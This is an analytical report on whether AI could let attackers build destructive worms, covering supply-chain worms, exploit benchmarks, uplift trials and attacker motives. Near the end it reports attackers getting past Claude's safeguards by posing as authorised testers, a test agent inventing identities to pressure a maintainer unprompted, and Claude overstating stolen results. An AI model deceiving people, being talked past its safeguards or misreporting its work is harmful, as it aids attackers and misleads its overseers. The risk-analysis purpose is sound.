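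WannaCry's code also suggests that building a reliable worm can be hard even for a TA4 state. State hackers wrote it, yet it contained numerous errors, and the kill switch was one of the most serious. NotPetya, by contrast, was sophisticated and well tested. Some people think WannaCry escaped by accident before it was finished, in which case its errors are not evidence that reliable worms are hard to build.

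The EternalBlue exploit probably took more working time than the rest of the WannaCry worm. One to five analysts working on EternalBlue for a year comes to 12 to 60 person-months. For the rest of WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti assume one to five hackers working for three to five months, or 3 to 25 person-months. Their middle assumptions imply 36 person-months for the exploit and 12 for the rest of the worm. But the two ranges overlap, and every headcount is a guess. Halstead and Righetti say that the timeline evidence is weak and the size of the gap unclear.

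NotPetya is one of the two main cases for the hypothesis, but it didn't rely entirely on elite exploits. It got into Ukrainian firms through their accounting software. Once inside, it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to other computers, including some that had been patched against the exploits.

### Worms that spread without elite exploits

Many early worms spread without a sophisticated exploit. ILOVEYOU, which reached about 50 million systems in 2000 and permanently corrupted documents, depended on people opening an email attachment. Email worms seem less viable now, as Halstead and Righetti note, but a new kind of worm spreads in another way.

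In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in npm, an online registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for a key that allows publishing to npm. If it found one, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the key could change and published new versions, which other developers then installed. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages within two days of the first known infection.

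The Shai-Hulud worm spread by itself, but it was not an elite exploit by Halstead and Righetti's definition, because someone had to install an infected package. It relied on stolen keys and programmers' trust in one another's code. It also stole data rather than destroying it, and did not affect Windows machines.

Several successors followed, and Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, says the method went from novel to ordinary within a year. The largest may be ChainDrop, from August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported it in more than 400 packages, but TechRadar published *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* the same day. The attackers got in through compromised accounts on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's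 title measure how widely the affected packages are used, not how many computers were infected.

Attackers don't always need new code. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026 the security firm Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented. The payload had evaded npm's malware scanning.

Some of these worms can do damage as well as steal. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, warned that a later version of Shai-Hulud could cripple the automated systems that a company uses to build and release its software. In October 2026, a variant infected the npm package of the company Tensorlake. According to Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, the variant deleted the victim's home directory if they cancelled the stolen GitHub keys, which is normally the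 first thing a victim should do.

So a worm can spread widely, and even destroy files, without an elite exploit. It is unclear from these cases whether such a worm could cause $1 billion of damage, because these worms mainly reach programmers' computers and build servers, and the registry can remove infected packages centrally. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, argues that npm could drastically slow such worms by requiring a person to approve every release with a phishing-resistant login method. No single organisation could have stopped WannaCry with such a rule change.

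The worm model leaves out the possibility that an attacker could build as damaging a worm without an elite exploit. Even a small chance of this would affect the estimate for TA2. On Halstead and Righetti's baseline medians, the chance that TA2 can both develop an elite exploit and complete the remaining steps is 0.1% × 8%, or 0.008%. Adding a hypothetical 1% chance of building such a worm without the exploit would make TA2 about 125 times as likely to be capable.

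Besides worms that need some user action, Halstead and Righetti leave out of scope two kinds of attack that reviewers suggested, one combining many weaker exploits for less well-defended software and the other using an AI-driven worm that rewrites itself to get past defences. They accept that AI could make such attacks possible before it can write elite exploits.

### Disagreement about criminal groups and smaller states

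All three survey groups think hobbyists and individual professionals almost certainly can't develop elite exploits, and that the strongest states almost certainly can. The groups disagree most about the two classes of actor in between. The table shows each group's median estimate for a year of effort, and the "both" rows show the product of the estimates for the two steps.

| Class and step | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
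|---|---|---|---|
| TA3: elite exploit | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| TA3: remaining steps | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| TA3: both | 2% | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| TA4: elite exploit | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| TA4: remaining steps | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA4: both | 33% | 15% | 67% |

For TA3, which includes the well-known criminal groups, the forecasters' combined figure is 250 times the experts', and for TA4 it is four to five times the experts'. Some experts gave TA4 states a 1–5% chance of developing an elite exploit and others gave them more than 50%, so the median of 27% may not be close to what any of them believed.

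Part of the difficulty with TA3 may be deciding who belongs in it. Halstead and Righetti say that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company behind two of the nine known exploits, could arguably count as TA3. But NSO has about 750 staff, many of them from Israeli intelligence, whereas TA3 is defined by a team of ten. A respondent with NSO in mind would give a much higher estimate than one thinking of a ransomware gang. The other precedent is the Conficker worm, which a TA3 group built with sophisticated elite exploits in 2008, before much of the improvement in security.

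The argument about TA4 is largely about North Korea. Its hackers have used zero-days, but Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which they used an elite one of their own. The experts' 55% for the remaining steps looks low, since North Korea released a worm within a month of getting the exploit. That estimate is easier to defend if the experts were thinking of a worm that works properly.

The experts' answers also fit the bottleneck hypothesis less well than Halstead and Righetti suggest. Halstead and Righetti write that all three groups consider the exploit much harder than the other tasks for every class. But the median expert gave TA3 a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps even with an exploit in hand, and gave TA2 a chance that rounds to zero. On those figures, most criminals given an elite exploit would still be unable to launch a destructive worm. On the forecasters' figures,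 TA3's chance of succeeding would double from 12.5% to 25% if its chance of completing the exploit step rose to 50%, and would quadruple to 50% if that step were certain.

### Attacks with no single bottleneck

A worm copies itself, so one good exploit can damage hundreds of thousands of computers with no further work from the attacker. By contrast, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds no single narrow technical bottleneck for a grid attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage.

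Damage on that scale would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about 700 million person-days without power at an average cost of about $140 each. GovAI calculates that such a blackout would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. If disruption is measured in person-days, the worst attack so far was equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for one day.

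The scenario resembles one published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's, in which an attack on the eastern US grid leaves 93 million people in 15 states without power. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's put the likelihood at about one in 200 and warned that insurers could lose more than $71 billion. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, explains that the hypothetical attackers targeted generators.

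Physically damaging critical equipment is also one of the two routes GovAI considers. The other is to trigger a cascading blackout, in which one failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. Either would require attacking dozens to hundreds of targets. The limiting factor appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many different skills and coordinate them across all those targets.

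Help with one step of an attack would achieve little. For example, if an attack needs 50 break-ins to succeed, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 0.5% (0.9^50). Making one break-in certain raises that chance to less than 0.6%, whereas raising all 50 to 99% brings it to about 60%. A real attack could probably succeed despite some failures, but the attacker would still need to be good at many things at once.

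Past attacks fit this picture, since states carried them out and their effects were limited. Russian malware cut power to Kyiv in 2016 by opening circuit breakers (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro (CSIS, *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*).

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers coordinate such a large attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The strongest states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so the effect of helping them is unclear, particularly as fear of retaliation restrains them outside active conflict.

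Grid attacks that cause $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests that they may provide more useful capability thresholds. They could still require substantial resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attack on a single regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers and assigns even that to an organisation at RAND's OC4 level, with around 100 people and up to $10 million. In its ransomware scenario, the attacker needs only about ten people and $1 million.

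## How much does AI add to an actor's capability?

Suppose a shop tests a new cutter on a bicycle lock clamped to a workbench, and it gets through in ten seconds. A locksmith using the cutter at a railway station opens nine out of ten locks. The average would-be thief opens two out of ten with it and one out of ten without it. To predict thefts, the railway company needs the average thief's success rates with and without the cutter, and the workbench result is little help in estimating them.

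Most tests of AI models measure what a model does alone, and some companies also report what their security experts achieve with it. Neither measures the input the worm model needs, which is how much better moderately skilled hackers do with the AI than similar hackers do without it. An AI can score well alone and still add little if its users don't know what to ask for or can't tell a working exploit from one that only looks right. But the user's skill matters less as the AI does more of the job by itself, and several results from 2026 suggest that this has started to happen.

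### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's benchmark score can't establish how dangerous the model is. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency by measuring how reliably the model performs, but it doesn't show whether attackers will use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, works for people with little expertise or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and whether more people can now attempt it.

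Their main example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Writing the messages was probably never what limited the number of attacks. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone could produce fluent fraudulent emails cheaply and in bulk, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names.

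Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot, such as why a script doesn't save its output. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered at least 90% of them without refusing. The share of correct answers ranged from 33% for Gemini to 55% for Claude. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the chatbots mainly sped up known techniques for people who already had some training.

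That rating was reasonable for the chatbots of early 2025. The same paper notes that AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of only answering questions, still took great skill to set up, and that attackers might adopt them more widely once they became easier to use. It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will find useful. This is a good reason to keep testing a broad range of skills, since scores that are weak evidence of present risk can still give early warning.

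### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

A team at Google DeepMind tried to choose tests according to what holds attackers back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, begin with a collection of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They built it partly from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they use incident records and expert estimates to find the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. They then test how far a model lowers the cost of those stages, and combine the results into a score for the whole basket. (SaferAI, a research group, goes further and maps benchmark scores onto attackers' chances at each step.)

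The effort AI saves an attacker depends on which stage of the work it speeds up. The rough figures for WannaCry are 36 person-months for the exploit and 12 for the rest of the worm. An AI that cut the work on the rest of the worm by 90% would reduce the total from 48 person-months to about 37, while a 90% cut to the work on the exploit would reduce it to about 16.

DeepMind's team tried its framework on an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. The team calls help with speed and scale throughput uplift, and distinguishes it from capability uplift, which lets people carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. Other models have long since overtaken the one tested, but the distinction is still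 useful.

Saving time and adding capability overlap, because capability is the chance of success within a set time. Saving time can bring an attack within reach, but only for people who were already fairly close. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a TA2 hacker could develop an elite exploit in a year at 0.1%. For illustration, assume this means that 0.1% of TA2 hackers could do it, and that the working time hackers need follows a lognormal distribution, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of three of the typical time. The typical hacker would then need about 30 years. An AI that doubled everyone's speed would raise the share who finish within a year from 0.1% to about 0.7%. For 25% to finish within three months, as Elite Exploit Uplift requires, everyone would have to work nearly 60 times as fast. A narrower spread of skill would change these numbers a lot, but a modest time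 saving clearly falls far short of the condition.

### What the models do alone

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In a two-week project with Mozilla, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

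Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and turned the Firefox exercise into a standard test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 further attempts it took control of part of the processor's working memory, an important step towards a full exploit. The blog post *It was in the system card* collects the later figures from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a model.

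| Model | Working Firefox exploits | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | Several hundred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 250 |

The jump is real, but almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of Firefox. The test also leaves out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the machine. None of these exploits would count as elite, because a browser exploit normally works only if the victim opens a page.

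Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded it across Anthropic's cyber tests, according to the Mythos 5.1 system card. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the score of 221 doesn't describe what an ordinary customer gets.

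In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics of the hype had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. Epoch AI explains that some of them were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

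The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole attacks as well as single skills. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

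Neither range had defenders who respond to an intrusion, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards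 against cyber misuse.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted on its harder ranges, argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But it isn't obvious where Zero Energy fits in the worm model. It doesn't require an exploit for software on 10 million machines, so it provides little evidence about the first part of capability. It is more relevant to the remaining steps, since NotPetya also had to move through company networks. However, an AI agent on a range can change its plan after every failure, while the creator of an ordinary worm has to anticipate failures. The result is therefore a more direct warning about break-ins at individual companies than about worms.

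The AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI now has too few long tasks to measure these two models properly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

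### What experts achieve with the models

The most impressive exploits come from security specialists who had early access to a model, plenty of computing and ways of checking its work. No single published exploit meets all four requirements for an elite exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, after an initial instruction, wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers. An attacker could use it to take complete control of a machine over a network without a password or any action by the victim. This meets three of the requirements, but Halstead and Righetti point out that FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of the world's servers, far short of the 10 million systems needed to meet the fourth. The same research team obtained eight exploits that gain the highest privileges on Windows, which is widespread enough, but an attacker must already have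 access to the machine to use them.

Anthropic's specialists also had more money to spend than a lone hacker would. They spent just under $20,000 running the model about a thousand times to search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, cost less than $50. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so $20,000 is the fairer price. That is about twice the budget of a TA2 operation, and the flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. A hacker could choose targets more carefully, and the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall, so the budget is unlikely to remain an obstacle for long.

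Defenders have benefited too. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that the model and others like it helped its engineers find and fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs. A few months earlier, AI bug reports were mostly a nuisance to open-source projects, because people could generate plausible but false reports in seconds that took maintainers hours to check.

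It is less clear how much of the rise in discoveries is due to a better model. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations securing their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already run other AI tools over the code when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the gain in discovery is uncertain but that exploit writing, which had been the missing skill in the worm model, improved sharply.

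### What less skilled people achieve

The best trial of uplift so far comes from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gave a random half of its 157 participants access to leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to attempt three complete attacks on practice systems. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

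AI access made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, novices completed the task 18 percentage points more often with AI, and participants with a technical background 5 points more often. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this gap could also be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests it helped people start the task more than finish it. Half of the people with AI access had requests refused, and some had to rephrase their request three times or more.

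A real effect may not produce a statistically significant result, especially in a trial of this size. For example, if 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of them completed the task, luck alone could easily change the difference between the groups by 20 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the chatbots of 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

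It also went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on the user's computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

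Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such attacks are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code. This is probably right for practice systems with known weaknesses and no defenders, but they ran the second test themselves instead of recruiting new novices. They knew that the challenges were solvable and what a correct solution looked like, which a novice attacking a real company wouldn't know.

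The other evidence is mixed. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely on a target program, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This is the closest published case to the kind of uplift that matters for worms. But it is an anecdote about professional engineers at the company that built the model, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how many others tried and failed.

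Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day contest on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the gains went to experienced teams, while less skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial suggested the opposite, that AI helps novices more. RAND's comparison is more trustworthy because it assigned participants at random, whereas teams in the contest chose whether to use AI, and stronger or weaker teams may have been more likely to choose it. If AI does mostly help people who are already good, it would widen the differences in skill within TA2 that the worm model ignores.

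### How far behind are open-weight models?

Halstead and Righetti's uplift scenario assumes open-weight models without safeguards, but the strongest models of 2026 are not of this kind. Anthropic, for example, at first limited Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, and more recent tests show a smaller gap. If the old gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns against this sort of projection because its comparison covers progress only up to February 2026 and can't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

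The gap between small open models and the strongest models may be smallest in recognising flaws, the skill that matters least for worms. Epoch AI cites the security startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw when shown the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, and easier still than exploiting it.

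### Has any result met the 25% condition?

No published result meets this standard, because nobody has tested whether TA2 hackers could develop elite exploits with three months of AI help and published the results. RAND's participants were mostly less skilled than TA2 hackers, had hours instead of months, and worked on practice systems. Anthropic's results show what the model can do when specialists direct it.

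Halstead and Righetti give a different reason for thinking that the condition has not been met, which is that no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is publicly available. But the condition is about what hackers could do with access to the most advanced models, and open release is an additional assumption about who has that access. The ability may already exist, even if attackers can't yet get hold of it. In that case, a company that waits for public misuse before deciding whether its model qualifies would find out too late.

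Of the company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists, Amazon's is the closest to Elite Exploit Uplift. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, but the threshold doesn't specify a percentage of people or a time limit. Several of the thresholds, including Amazon's, describe the uplift only as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge how much is enough.

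In the survey, the median superforecaster expected the condition to be met in 2030 and the median expert expected 2032. Mythos Preview arrived less than a year after the survey. This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, but a late date had been plausible because models could rarely exploit the flaws they found, and Mythos Preview removed that weakness.

AISI's doubling times give a rough idea of how much the dates should move. A respondent who assumed an eight-month doubling time in August 2025, and expected the condition to be met at the start of 2030, was expecting between six and seven doublings. At 4.7 months each, these would take about two and a half years, which moves the date to early 2028. The same calculation moves the start of 2032 to spring 2029. Nobody knows whether respondents reasoned this way, and task length is only loosely related to elite exploits. The revised dates could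 also still be too late, because recent models are ahead of the 4.7-month trend.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Most of the 12,000 cases in DeepMind's collection are mundane. State-backed groups and others used AI to look up known vulnerabilities, polish fraudulent emails, fix scripts and sort through documents. They could already do nearly all of this without AI.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90%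 of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions.

Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also overstated the results, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check it. They relied mainly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. A Chinese state group could have carried out the same break-ins with more staff, so this is a clear example of throughput uplift.

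In early 2026, Amazon's security team described a less capable attacker. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. The attackers used AI to plan the work and write the tools. They looked for firewalls whose login page was open to the internet and tried weak passwords, rather than exploiting a flaw in the firewalls themselves. When they came up against better-protected systems, they tended to give up and move on. AI gave people with limited skills the reach of a much larger team, which could be called capability uplift for that kind of campaign, but it didn't enable them to write an advanced exploit.

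Other incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real outside targets during hacking tests. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an agent in an AISI test that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic says that Claude didn't find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities in the first incidents it disclosed.

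These incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, at least where security is weak. They don't show AI providing the elite exploit that a major worm needs. The gains in speed and scale would also barely change the worm formula's result, because it counts only the first attack, and a spy who breaks into 30 companies instead of three hasn't made a worm more likely. The same gains could matter a great deal for espionage, theft and ransomware, where the damage grows with the number of victims.

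Some AI-assisted attacks are also less likely to enter the public record. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign in detail because the attackers used AI running on its servers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines are much less visible to its developer. And a state that used AI to write an elite exploit would have strong reasons to keep it secret, as the NSA kept EternalBlue secret.

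## What decides whether a capable actor attacks?

Because willingness describes a whole class of attackers, a class can score high because its members are hostile or because it has many members. Suppose only one capable hobbyist in 200,000 would release a data-damaging worm. A million capable hobbyists would then include five such people on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The strongest class contains only about five states, so its willingness depends on what those particular governments want and fear.

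### What past attackers wanted

The history behind the estimates comes from Tom Johansmeyer's *Perception Shapes Reality* (2024), a paper on cyber insurance. Its dataset covers 21 costly events between 1998 and 2023, 17 of them worms. Thirteen of the worms appeared between 1999 and 2004, followed by the Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. There were no more until WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

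Halstead and Righetti inferred the purpose of each worm. Some worms appear in two rows of the table because their purposes are uncertain.

| Apparent aim | Fairly clear | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry | SoBig, MyDoom |
| Damage to a particular target | Yaha, NotPetya | Code Red, MyDoom |
| Widespread destruction | – | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Sasser |
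| Showing skill | – | ILOVEYOU, Sasser |
| Unknown | Klez, Nimda, SirCam, SQL Slammer, Swen | – |

A group called the Indian Snakes released Yaha for openly political reasons, to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites. The creator of ILOVEYOU apparently wanted to prove his skill, and the authorities suspected the same of Sasser's creator. The man behind Melissa said the damage was an accident, which may or may not be true.

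Halstead and Righetti see no obvious way the attackers could have made money from the five worms with no known motive, so they infer that the aim was destruction or showing off. Curiosity seems just as possible to me, since an experiment that got out of hand would look much the same from outside.

An attacker can cause global damage without wanting to. North Korea apparently released WannaCry for money, and could foresee that it would do serious economic harm. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also hurt Russian companies. An estimate of willingness therefore has to include attackers who would accept worldwide damage as a side effect, or who wrongly think they can contain it, as well as those who want it.

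### What the record leaves out

The dataset understates how often people attempt worm attacks, because it includes a worm only if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source put the losses above $800 million. Johansmeyer told Halstead and Righetti that more than 25 companies would definitely count as significant and more than ten plausibly would. Someone whose worm died out after infecting a few hundred machines was just as willing to attack as the creator of ILOVEYOU but doesn't appear. The dataset also omits EternalRocks, whose developer abandoned it in 2017.

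Other flaws bias the list in the opposite direction. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) extends it to 24 events and explains how he chose the loss figures. Many come from popular articles ranking the worst viruses ever. For eight events, his only source is Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. He also rejected the FBI's figure of $80 million for Melissa as an outlier. If that figure is right, Melissa falls far below the threshold. He acknowledges relying on his own judgement and invites others to improve on his estimates.

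Halstead and Righetti distrust the loss figures but accept the decline in worms, saying they have found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time. But Mi2g produced its estimates about twenty years ago, so its exaggerations would have helped push early worms over the threshold but not later ones. Infection counts, which come from separate sources, are better evidence of a real decline. Besides ILOVEYOU, Klez reached about 7 million systems and SirCam about 2.3 million. Johansmeyer's longer list adds no worm after 2017. Its entries for 2023 and 2024 are other kinds of event, including the CrowdStrike outage, which was not an attack.

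He also leaves out attacks on a single victim, however expensive. This is sensible for a study of worms, but it means the list can't show how often criminals or states choose to wreck one company.

### Lone hackers

A hobbyist or individual professional may attack for a political cause, for admiration, or for the pleasure of causing chaos. The main deterrent is prison, and the police have caught a fair number of worm writers. But deterrence would have to work on nearly everyone in this class to reduce its willingness to attack by much.

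Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine worms that such people released with destructive motives from 1998 to 2005, or one every 0.7 to 1.5 years. If attacks at that rate came at random times, the chance of at least one in a given year would be between 49% and 76%. Their willingness estimates are higher, at 99% for hobbyists (TA1) and 85% for individual professionals (TA2). Estimates above the historical rate are reasonable because they assume that everyone has the skill to attack, and even in 2001 most people who wanted to release a worm presumably couldn't write one.

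One reason for caution is that, of the worms that lone hackers released or may have released, only ILOVEYOU and SirCam were built to damage data. The others mostly clogged networks, switched off antivirus software or sent spam. Someone willing to jam the internet for a day to impress friends might not be willing to wipe a hospital's records.

The second reason is that hackers may have changed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the criminal side of hacking became a service industry. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small groups of enthusiasts prized technical mastery and distrusted authority. Since the 2000s, much of the work has been renting out ready-made tools, which takes little skill and is often dull. Someone who would once have released a worm to become famous may now be trying to earn a few hundred dollars a week from spam websites.

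If so, hobbyist worms disappeared partly because hobbyists lost interest, whereas Halstead and Righetti attribute the disappearance to better security. The difference could matter even in a class of a million. If the average number of willing hobbyists fell from five to 0.5, the chance of at least one would drop from over 99% to about 39%. I doubt the number fell that far, because people on the forums still admire technical skill, but nobody has measured the change.

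### Criminal groups and the need for profit

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have poor security. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, and an attack that works on a few victims can still lose money overall.

They use the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. Suppose the trick opens one account in a thousand, an open account is worth $500, and finding out a dog's name takes $2 of work. The average victim then brings in 50 cents and costs $2. The attacker loses $1.50 per victim, even though each success looks like easy money. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is theirs.)

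*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they hit from targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. The first kind reaches many more people. To compete, a targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average and a way to identify them.

A worm spreads at almost no extra cost per victim, but collecting money from those victims is harder. Ransomware gangs often negotiate with each victim, so 200,000 small victims can be worth less than a handful of rich ones. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000 from around 230,000 infected machines, or roughly $1 per machine. The worm did about $4,000 of damage for every dollar it collected. Errors in the code and payment system partly explain the low revenue, and a competent gang would have earned more. If AI could negotiate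 with thousands of victims at once, worms might become more attractive to criminals, increasing their willingness to attack as well as their capability.

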